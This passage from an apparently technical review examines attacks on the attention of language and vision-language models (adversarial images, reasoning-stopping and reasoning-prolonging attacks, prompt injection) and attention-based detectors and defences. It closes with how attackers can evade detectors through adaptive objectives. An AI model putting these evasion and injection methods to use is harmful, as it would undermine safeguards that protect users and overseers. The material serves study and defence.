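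Attention knockout can also be used in vision-language models. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), which doesn't study attacks, describes separate knockouts for the question tokens and the answer tokens. These could help trace how an attacked photograph leads to an error. If the model still gave the wrong answer when the answer tokens could no longer attend to the image, the error would probably have reached the question tokens already.

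Such a test is harder to interpret than the one on jailbreak suffixes. When Ben-Tov and colleagues cut off the suffix, the model still had the complete request, but a model cut off from an altered photograph has no evidence about the bus and can only guess the right answer. With an adversarial patch, a researcher could block only the tokens under the patch, but the encoder may already have spread the patch's influence to the tokens that show the bus.

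## How misdirected attention changes multi-step reasoning

A misread image can do more harm when a model uses chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering. The false observation becomes part of the text, and the model generates every later step from both that text and the image.

In a hypothetical example, a bar chart shows that a shop sold 50 bicycles in 2024 and 80 in 2025. A user asks how many the shop will sell in 2026 if sales rise by the same number again. An attacker has altered the chart slightly, and the model reads the second bar as 60.

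| Step | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2025 | 80 | 60 |
| Increase since 2024 | 80 − 50 = 30 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Forecast for 2026 | 80 + 30 = 110 | 60 + 10 = 70 |

Both calculations in the last column are correct. The forecast is still 40 too low, twice the size of the misreading, because the calculation uses the 2025 figure twice. If the user had only asked whether sales rose, the answer would have been correct despite the misreading.

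Once the model has written "60" in its answer, it can take the number from there when generating later tokens, instead of from the visual tokens of the bar. It could still correct itself by attending to the bar again, but only if those visual tokens still encode 80. If the perturbation has corrupted them, a second reading will probably give 60 again.

Here the model misreads the chart but reasons correctly from what it read. An attack could also corrupt the reasoning while perception stays correct, so that the model writes "80" and then gets the subtraction wrong. Or it could change how long the model reasons, so that it guesses before calculating anything or keeps rechecking the chart until it reaches its output limit. All of these can lower accuracy by the same amount, so an accuracy score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

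Perception errors also spread without an attacker. In geometry examples from *Hierarchical Process Reward Models are Symbolic Vision Learners* (2025), models misidentified a vertex or an angle at the start, which made the whole chain of reasoning fail. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) studies how a model's earlier hallucinations affect its later answers.

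### Attention to the image in long answers

*Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out that the image's share of attention tends to shrink simply because the text grows. With 576 visual tokens, 50 question tokens and equal logits, the image gets 92% of the attention before the answer begins and 22% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A falling share therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has come to favour text over images.

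Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, measured how attention to the image declines as QVQ-72B-Preview, an open multimodal reasoning model, writes its answer. In the attention maps they examined, little attention to the image remained after about the first fifth of the answer. They then removed the image partway through and let the model finish from its own text. On mathematical questions that the model couldn't answer from the text alone, accuracy was 43.1% with the image present throughout and 40.9% when it was removed at the halfway point. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

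The removal test is better evidence than the attention maps, because it shows that the second half of the answer hardly depends on the image. That may be reasonable if the model has already written down everything it needs from the image. But it also means the model probably won't correct a false observation from the first half.

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning initially helped three open multimodal models, but the benefit levelled off or partly reversed as answers got longer. On two tests that depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak. When they had GPT-5 classify wrong answers from one model, Vision-R1, it attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic.

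Many of the perception errors disappeared when the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. But they counted an error as recoverable if any of several interruptions gave the right answer, which they acknowledge is a loose measure. On a question with four options, five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time.

Inserting the image again at four points in the reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. This gain is weak support for Tian and colleagues' claim that fading attention to the image is the fundamental cause holding multimodal reasoning back. Reinserting the image also adds fresh visual tokens, so the test changes more than the attention weights. *Remember-R1* (2026) tracks attention to the image in an example answer and also describes the model gradually relying less on visual evidence.

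All of these measurements come from models that were not under attack. They suggest that an early misreading is likely to persist through a long answer, but they don't show how attention develops when the image is adversarial.

### The "Stop Reasoning!" experiments

An early study asked whether step-by-step reasoning protects a model from adversarial images. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, attacked MiniGPT-4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, with full access to each model and a perturbation limit of 16 on the 0–255 colour scale. The models answered multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, which requires common sense about a photograph, and ScienceQA, which draws on school science. The researchers compared three attacks:

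- The answer attack alters the image to make the model choose a wrong option, and its objective covers only the letter of that option.
- The rationale attack also pushes the written reasoning away from the original.
- The stop-reasoning attack alters the image so that the model begins with the final answer, skipping the reasoning the user asked for, and chooses a wrong option.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

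| Model and test | Direct answer, no attack | Direct answer, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B, A-OKVQA | 61.4 | 0.8 | 16.1 | 29.1 | 2.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B, ScienceQA | 66.3 | 1.2 | 31.5 | 44.4 | 11.2 |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 34.8 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 34.6 | 3.7 | 34.7 | 28.9 | 20.0 |
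| LLaVA-1.5, A-OKVQA | 92.2 | 0.7 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 83.2 | 1.1 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 22.4 |

Models kept far more correct answers under the answer attack when they reasoned, but the comparison favours reasoning because Wang and colleagues used only questions that each model answered correctly with it. Accuracy with reasoning therefore started at 100%, whereas OpenFlamingo answered 34.8% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly without reasoning. The attack cut OpenFlamingo's accuracy to about a tenth of its starting level in both cases. On LLaVA-1.5, however, reasoning made a large difference even after allowing for the unequal start.

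Some of the remaining robustness may be due to a less effective search. To save time, the attack updated the model's written output only once every ten steps. It could spend those steps changing the answer that followed one rationale, and the model could then write a different rationale at the next update.

The stop-reasoning attack removed most of the protection that reasoning had provided. Under this attack, MiniGPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in only about 5% of cases on A-OKVQA. None of the three attack objectives includes attention weights, so the study shows that an image can cut reasoning short, but not that shifted attention is the cause.

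When the answer attack succeeded, the rationale also changed in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, although the attack's objective had no term for the rationale. In one example, the model described part of a monkey's colouring as white and concluded that the animal was a panda, which follows fairly sensibly from the false observation. In 100 examples per model under the rationale attack, wrong answers usually came with changes to words that the answer depended on, while changes to incidental details tended to leave the answer correct. This is consistent with errors spreading through the text, but the corrupted image could also have caused the false statement and the wrong answer independently.

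### Later tests with adversarial images

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1 reasoning models more resistant to many text attacks, with success rates often falling towards zero. Longer reasoning helped much less against adversarial images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs optimised to fool other models, the attack's success rate on a version of o1 with vision fell only from 46% to 39%, according to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*.

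McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help much if the model's representation of the image is badly damaged. They tested this on the same photographs, using ordinary models and two versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The table shows accuracy in percent. The two larger models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
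|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 (light adversarial training) | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 (extensive adversarial training) | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

They conclude that reasoning significantly improved accuracy on attacked images only after adversarial training. This conclusion depends on a strict threshold for significance, because reasoning corrected a net 13 photographs for LLaVA-1.5 and 19 for the lightly trained version, which are not clearly different. The pattern across models is more convincing. Each of the three ordinary models gained about 5 points less from reasoning on attacked images than on clean ones, while the two adversarially trained models gained as much on attacked images as on clean ones.

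In one example, two versions of the reasoning model InternVL 3.5 reasoned about an attacked photograph of a weevil. The adversarially trained version mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The ordinary version mentioned it four times, wrote that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to use the right evidence, but also to build on a false observation.

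Some models include a visual step in their reasoning. VisCoT, for example, predicts which part of the image matters, crops it, and answers from the crop and the full image together. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this procedure on two models with eight kinds of ordinary image damage and four standard adversarial attacks. Models that used the crop were usually more accurate than those that didn't, on both clean and damaged images, but they lost a larger share of their accuracy when the image was damaged (26.3% on average, against 18.6%).

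The difference is smaller for the four adversarial attacks alone, where the published results average a loss of 43% with the crop and 38% without it. Many of the individual figures are also unreliable, because a model that starts at 9% accuracy can lose most of it through a few wrong answers. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra fragility to the crop, since worse crops accompanied larger losses. The model passes a bad crop on to the next step as evidence, much like the misread bar in the chart.

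Other models use latent reasoning, which replaces written steps with a few internal vectors. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they all derive from, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. On V*, a test of small visual details, accuracy fell from 70–73% to 0–6% for the latent models and from 42% to 9% for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL also kept somewhat more accuracy than the latent models on two other visual tests. However, Qwen2.5-VL wasn't especially stable either, since random noise alone reduced its accuracy on one of those tests, MMStar, from 56% to 30%.

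These results provide little evidence about how errors spread through several reasoning steps. The attack targeted the model's preference for an answer just before the latent reasoning began. When Chen and colleagues replaced the latent vectors with zeros, accuracy hardly changed, so the models were barely using those steps, and an error in them would have had little effect on the answer.

### Reasoning that runs too long

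An attacker may want the model to keep reasoning, because long answers cost money and slow the service for other users. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a text model open its answer with a short expression of doubt. The researchers noticed that tokens late in the answer gave more attention to this opening in successful attacks than in failed ones, particularly after words the model uses to reconsider its reasoning.

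The attack therefore adds a loss that rewards this attention, summed over the layers. A second loss makes the doubtful opening more likely, and a third makes the model less certain of each next word. The black-box version can't compute attention weights, so it replaces the attention loss with one based on the probabilities of output tokens. The table shows the average answer length on two sets of mathematical problems.

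| Model and test | Tokens, no attack | Tokens, Chatter Attack | Tokens, black-box version | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, Chatter Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 424 | 13,346 | 7,847 | 99.4% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1,271 | 9,578 | 6,661 | 92.5% | 16.4% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 991 | 3,298 | 3,150 | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 3,007 | 5,303 | 4,800 | 94.4% | 61.1% |
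| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | 253 | 1,980 | 1,183 | 97.8% | 71.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 390 | 1,893 | 2,439 | 81.3% | 52.0% |

The attack clearly prolongs reasoning, but the black-box results suggest that it doesn't need the attention loss to do so. Without that loss, the answers were still far longer than normal, and in one case longer than under the full attack. The two versions also search for prompts differently, so the difference in their answer lengths doesn't show how much the attention loss contributes.

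Miao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to responses that reached the length limit before giving a final answer, so it does not necessarily show that the model reasoned its way to wrong conclusions.

In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide somewhat better evidence that attention plays a causal role. They changed the attention weights in five text models while the models were generating answers. When a classifier detected excessive rechecking or a loop, they moved the prompt's share of attention towards its normal level for an answer of that length. They also reduced attention to words that the model attended to much more in its own answer than in the prompt. The share of answers stuck in a loop fell by 9.8 percentage points on average. This shows that attention helps sustain some loops, but not that it started them, since weakening attention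 to repeated words could interrupt repetition whatever its cause.

Images can prolong reasoning too. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) places text in the scene that a robot's model reads through its camera. The attacker chooses wording that provokes long reasoning and does not optimise attention. Responses took 4.5 times as long on Kimi-VL, 3.5 times on Qwen3-VL and almost 17 times on Gemma3.

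### What attacks on attention have been shown to do

Attacks that explicitly target attention have caused perception errors in multimodal models. Silva and colleagues' attention loss led to captions describing things that weren't in the photograph, and LAMP caused wrong answers about sets of images. These studies scored captions and final answers but didn't check the steps in between, so they don't show how far a false observation propagates through a chain of reasoning.

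The evidence linking attention to reasoning that is too long or too short comes from text models. The Chatter Attack uses an attention loss to help prolong their answers. The stop-reasoning attack and attacks that place text in front of robots affect multimodal models, but neither uses an attention objective.

No study appears to have shown that an attack on attention can corrupt a multimodal model's reasoning while its perception stays correct. The AttnGCG experiments did not test reasoning. The gap exists partly because the subject is new. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), a survey of multimodal reasoning, describes research on attacks against these models as in its early stages.

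Such a failure is plausible because something similar happens without an attacker. *Vision Matters* (2025) reports that text-only models given captions solved problems about images at least as well as multimodal models given the images. This suggests that a multimodal model can describe a picture accurately and then fail to use the description. An attack might make this worse by drawing attention away from the correct description in the model's own answer.

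To demonstrate it, researchers would have to check the model's observations separately from its conclusions. In the chart example, the attacked model would have to write "80" but get the forecast wrong more often than it does with the clean chart. The "Wrong-Think" test in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) leaves the image unchanged and starts the model's reasoning with a misleading passage, which separates the influence of false text from that of a damaged image. But the tester writes the false text, so the test can't show whether an attacker could cause the same error by shifting attention.

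## Defences that detect, correct or train against attention shifts

An attack may leave a recognisable pattern in the attention weights even if that pattern doesn't cause the model to fail. A defender can therefore use attention to detect attacks without knowing exactly how they work. Correcting the attention is harder, because it helps only if the tokens that regain attention still hold the right information.

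### Attention that drifts from the instruction

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model has to process, such as an email or a web page. For example, an email that a user wants summarised might tell the model to ignore the request and do something else. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that certain attention heads then move their focus from the user's instruction to the injected one, a shift they call the distraction effect. They measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to the user's instruction. The styles of injection that succeeded more often left less attention on that instruction.

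Most heads show the effect too weakly to be useful. To find the others, Hung and colleagues told the model to say a random word, gave it 30 harmless sentences as data, and then repeated this with a basic injection added to each sentence. They kept a head if

(μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the attention that the head gives to the instruction. A head whose mean drops from 0.6 to 0.1 passes if both standard deviations are 0.05, but fails if they are 0.1. In Llama-3-8B, 0.3% of the heads passed, or about 3 of 1,024. Attention Tracker averages the attention to the instruction over these heads and flags the prompt if this focus score falls below a threshold.

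Hung and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless input, where guessing gives 0.5. On two collections of short prompts, Attention Tracker reached 0.97 to 1.00 with five text models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Using only the selected heads instead of all of them raised the result for Llama-3-8B on one collection from 0.82 to 0.99. The detector adds almost no running time, but it requires access to the model's attention weights.

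Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on the same models in more realistic conditions. In AgentDojo, the hardest of their benchmarks, an agent uses software tools to read data such as bank records and workplace messages, and the injection is somewhere in the tools' output.

They also built an alternative, AttnDA, that uses every head. It gives each head the weight

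w = (μ_attack − μ_normal) / (σ²_attack + σ²_normal)

with a small correction for stability, so heads that separate attacks more reliably count for more. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models. "Original data" means the simple sentences that Hung and colleagues used to select heads.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, original data | AttnDA, original data | Attention Tracker, trained on the benchmark | AttnDA, trained on the benchmark |
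|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Attention Tracker did little better than guessing on AgentDojo. One likely reason is the length of the tool outputs. With equal logits, a 20-token instruction gets 29% of the attention beside 50 tokens of data but only 1% beside 2,000, even without an attack. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data barely lowered the focus score, but AgentDojo's tool outputs are much longer than the prompts in the deepset collection.

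Attacks also don't always draw attention away from the instruction. On AgentDojo, 42% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B gave the instruction a larger share of attention under attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads, while AttnDA can use them.

AttnDA's 0.94 on AgentDojo needs some caution because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples for training and testing combined. Reaching that score also requires training examples from the setting where the detector will run. AttnDA reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo after training on any of the other three benchmarks. Still, attention seems to be a fairly stable signal compared with hidden states. When Kawasaki and Lee trained on one benchmark and tested on another, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75, while a classifier that used the model's hidden states averaged 0.58.

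Reading the attention weights can also take a lot of memory. With 2,048 tokens, both attention-based detectors raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 GB, because the software had to store the full grid of weights for every head. The detectors need only the last row of each grid, so a better implementation could avoid most of this increase.

### An unrelated question about the image

Attention Tracker compares an instruction with text data, so it doesn't directly apply to altered photographs. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) detect these photographs by asking the model an extra question unrelated to the user's, such as "Is there a clock?". They ignore the answer and look at how its first word attends to the image.

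In their main test, Zhang and colleagues used InstructBLIP, whose language model has 32 layers and receives 32 visual tokens. For each token in each layer, the detector keeps the highest attention weight among the heads, which gives 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier then uses these numbers to label the image as clean or attacked. They trained the classifier on 5,000 clean photographs from COCO and attacked versions of the same photographs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They asked the model a yes-or-no question because attention patterns on clean images were more regular than with other types of question.

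The table shows results for attacks on the model's output. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Test images | Perturbation limit | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8/255 | 96.5% | 1% |
| COCO | 4/255 | 82.8% | 1% |
| COCO | 2/255 | 38.2% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 93.8% | 10% |
| ImageNet, three questions | 8/255 | 90.3% | 6% |

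A false-alarm rate of 10% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. Asking three questions and flagging an image only when all three raise an alarm helps somewhat but requires more computation.

Zhang and colleagues blame the false alarms on differences between the attacks in training and testing. This can't be right, because false alarms come from clean images, which no attack has touched. Their figures suggest that the source of the photographs matters instead, since the rate is 1% on COCO, where the training images came from, and 10% on ImageNet. (They also report 10% for one test on COCO, but every figure in that test is identical to the ImageNet result, so it is probably a copying error.)

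PIP also detected 98% to 100% of the Attack-Bard photographs on four versions of InstructBLIP, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 11%.

None of these attacks explicitly targets attention, and the probe question differs from the question used in the attack. The unusual pattern therefore probably comes from damaged visual tokens, which attention offers a convenient way to detect. This could make PIP useful against many kinds of attack, but its success provides little evidence about whether attention causes the failures.

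### Restoring a map or restoring the weights

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) uses "attention" to mean a map of how well each part of an image matches a text. Its method, TGA-ZSR, takes the dot product of each patch's vector in CLIP with the text embedding of the correct label, so patches that resemble a dog score highly for "dog". This calculation doesn't use a softmax over queries and keys, and the method doesn't correct attention weights. When an attack moves the high scores from the dog to the background, the features have changed, but the attention weights may or may not have.

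TGA-ZSR fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images with the loss

L = L_CE + αL_AR + βL_AMC

The first term rewards the correct label. L_AR is the distance between the new model's map for the attacked image and the original model's map for the clean one. L_AMC compares the two models' maps for the clean image to stop fine-tuning from changing the model too much.

Yu and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a small collection of labelled photographs, and measured average accuracy over 16 collections. The perturbation limit was 1/255.

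| Model | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.9% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned with L_CE | 29.5% | 45.0% |
| L_AR added | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| L_AMC added | 42.0% | 56.5% |

Pulling the attacked map back towards the clean one added only about 2 points of robustness. Adding L_AMC, which never uses an attacked image, gave a much larger gain. The difference might depend on the order in which the researchers added the terms, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that the method works mainly by correcting shifted attention. When they replaced the text-guided map with Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps from gradients, accuracy was 29.5% on attacked images and 45.0% on clean ones, the same as with L_CE alone.

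The method's advantage also depends on the attack. Against 100 steps of projected gradient descent, TGA-ZSR averaged 42.1%, compared with 32.5% for PMG-AFT, an earlier method that keeps CLIP's features close to the original ones during fine-tuning. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, TGA-ZSR scored 30.9% and PMG-AFT 30.8%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this improvement is limited. They also used a different β for the AutoAttack test, so TGA-ZSR's two scores come from differently trained models.

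Averaged over perturbation limits of 1, 2 and 4/255, TGA-ZSR scored 20.5% and PMG-AFT 19.3%. If their results at 1/255 were close to those in the main test, TGA-ZSR must have been about 3 points worse than PMG-AFT at the two larger limits. In a later comparison on Flickr30k, reported in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 49.3% of attacked images with TGA-ZSR, 54.7% with PMG-AFT and 56.8% with a newer method, AGFT.

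A defender can also change the real attention weights while the model runs, without retraining it. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduce the largest weights, Dyslexify switches off attention heads, and *Seeing No Evil* boosts attention to the system prompt. Each of these methods can serve as a defence of this kind.

How well such a correction works depends on what the attack damaged. The attention head in the earlier example gave the bus 88% of its attention and had an output of 1.76. If an attack lowers only the logits of the bus tokens, restoring the original weights brings the output back to 1.76. If the attack also halves the tokens' values, restoring the weights raises the output only from 0.73 to 0.88. This is a reason to expect run-time corrections to work better against injected text, which leaves the original instruction intact, than against perturbed images.

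### Vision encoders trained on attacked images

Adversarial training tries to prevent the damage in the encoder. TeCoA, the first method of this kind for CLIP, fine-tunes the encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs paired with their labels as text. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) argues that this distorts what the encoder has learned about anything outside those labels, which makes a language model connected to the encoder perform worse.

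Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. For each image x, it searches for the perturbed version z, within the limit ε, that moves CLIP's embedding furthest from the original. It then adjusts the encoder φ to reduce that distance:

L_FARE = max ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖², for ‖z − x‖_∞ ≤ ε

The new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's output, so it can replace the original in LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

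The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with encoders trained at two limits. The attacks had full access to the model, including the new encoder. CIDEr is on a scale 100 times larger than in the earlier table. POPE tests whether the model wrongly identifies absent objects as present in the image.

| Test | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 2/255 | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, clean (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 |
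| COCO captions, attacked at 4/255 | 3.1 | 31.0 | 40.9 |
| VQAv2 questions, clean (accuracy) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| VQAv2 questions, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 30.5 |
| Questions about text in images, clean | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| POPE, clean (F1 score) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Science questions, clean | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

FARE was most effective against an attacker who wanted the model to write one particular sentence. With the original encoder, a perturbation of 2/255 was enough to succeed in all 150 attempts. That is also the limit at which PIP missed most attacks, though on a different model. With the encoder trained at 4/255, no attempt succeeded at either 2/255 or 4/255. (With 150 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.)

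Attacks that aimed only to cause wrong answers were much more effective. Even with the stronger FARE encoder, an attack with perturbations of up to 4/255 cut accuracy on VQAv2 from 68.3% to 30.5%. Stopping the model from writing a sentence chosen by the attacker is evidently easier than keeping its perception accurate.

Performance on clean images also drops more than the small loss on science questions suggests. The stronger encoder lost a quarter of the original accuracy on text in images and 8 points on POPE, so a defence against attacks that cause hallucination can make hallucination more common when nobody is attacking. Schlarmann and colleagues' claim that FARE lowers hallucination is true only in comparison with TeCoA.

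They tested reasoning only on clean images, whereas McDonald and colleagues' tests of LLaVA with a FARE encoder also covered attacked ones.

FARE's training objective has no term for attention. If FARE keeps the visual tokens close to their clean versions, it should also keep the keys and values computed from them close, which would indirectly prevent some attention shifts. But the objective covers only the single vector in which CLIP summarises an image, whereas LLaVA uses the patch tokens. Silva and colleagues' attention loss, which targets attention between patches, would therefore be an informative test of FARE. Training against small perturbations also doesn't necessarily protect against a visible adversarial patch.

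*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) presents a later method, QT-AFT, that uses text in training again. The paper argues that TeCoA overfits, and QT-AFT aims to guide fine-tuning with better text than class labels.

### Limits on the attention scores

A more direct way to prevent capture would be to limit the logits, so that no key's logit can exceed the others by as much as it does in Attention-Fool. If the model scales every query and key to length 1 and multiplies their dot product by a constant s, all logits lie between −s and s, so no two can differ by more than 2s. The table shows the largest attention weight that one of 576 tokens could reach if all the others had the lowest possible logit.

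| s | Largest possible lead | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 41% |
| 5 | 10 | 97% |

With s = 1, no patch can capture much attention, but the model also cannot attend strongly to the bus when a user asks about it. With s = 5, the model can attend sharply to one token, so an attacker can again try to make it attend to the wrong one. A limit on the logits can still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to align the key closely with the queries and gains nothing from making the key longer.

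Many newer transformers already normalise queries and keys, mainly to keep training stable. A common version scales each query and key vector to a root mean square of 1 and divides their dot product by √d. With d = 128 dimensions, logits can still range from −11.3 to 11.3 before any learned rescaling, so this hardly limits the attention weights.

Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each token would remove the fixed total of attention weight. A patch could then gain weight without automatically reducing the weight on the bus, but it could still add a misleading value to the output.

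Evidence from other changes to the architecture is not very encouraging. In Takahashi and colleagues' tests, differential attention was usually no safer than ordinary attention, and an attack aimed at its two attention maps might be even more effective. Deformable transformers resisted earlier attacks, but Alam and colleagues succeeded by attacking their pointers. New designs therefore need testing with attacks built for them, because surviving older attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

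### Attackers who know the defence

The same problem affects detectors. If a detector flags a prompt when its focus score FS falls below a threshold τ, an attacker who knows this and has access to the model can add a penalty to the objective:

L = L_attack + λ · max(0, τ − FS)

The penalty is zero as long as the focus score stays above the threshold. The attacker then looks for an input that makes the model fail without triggering the alarm. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack because it is designed for a particular defence.

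Whether this works depends on how much the attack depends on the attention pattern the detector monitors. If the model fails only when it stops attending to the instruction, keeping the focus score high should also make the attack fail. If the drop in attention is a side effect, the attacker may be able to avoid it easily. Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout experiments suggest that jailbreak suffixes need a good deal of attention. But Eddoubi and colleagues found successful prefixes that left most of the attention on the request, so an attacker may have other options. Adaptive attacks that target attention have already defeated some defences that fine-tune models to resist prompt injection.

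When the defence is a fine-tuned encoder, an ordinary attack with full access to the model is already largely adaptive, because the defence is in the model's own parameters. Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE this way. For attacks meant to make the model output a chosen sentence, they used 10,000 steps after finding that 500 were much less effective. Their results also show that a weaker test can make a defence look stronger than it is. When they optimised images on LLaVA with the original encoder and then switched to the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, the caption score was 115.5, about as good as on clean images. The score was only 31.0 when they optimised the images on the defended model itself.

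Schlarmann and colleagues are more cautious about jailbreaks. They call their test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness, since better attacks could appear. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. An adversarial image with a perturbation limit of 16/255 raised these counts to 24 and 15, and one with a limit of 64/255 raised them to 36 and 23.

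A weaker test may also explain some odd results in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which compares run-time defences with fine-tuned encoders. A version of CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA scored 60.3% on clean general photographs and 58.9% on attacked ones. On photographs of scenes, its accuracy was 17.2% on clean images and 17.8% on attacked ones. An attack optimised on the model itself should rarely raise its accuracy. Perhaps the researchers optimised the images on the original CLIP, in which case the comparison would overstate the robustness of the fine-tuned encoders.

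TGA-ZSR was also tested against attacks on the defended model, and AutoAttack removed nearly all of its lead. Yu and colleagues respond that their simple form of text-guided attention may need further refinement.

The main evidence for the two detectors comes from attacks that were not designed to evade them. Zhang and colleagues varied the attack method, the photographs and the size of the perturbation, but report no attack that tries to avoid detection. They also found that a simple rule using only 2 of the 1,024 attention values classified 88% of images correctly. This makes the detector easy to understand, but may also make it easier to evade. The defender could keep the probe question secret or change it often, although an attacker might respond by optimising the image on many questions at once.

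Hung and colleagues note that many defences have failed against attacks built for defended systems, but their main experiments use fixed injections. LLMail-Inject is a more realistic test because its emails come from a competition in which people adapted their attacks to a simulated email assistant. Attention Tracker reached an AUROC of 0.89 on these emails without further training. However, the competitors were trying to get past the assistant, not Attention Tracker, so they had no reason to keep the focus score high.
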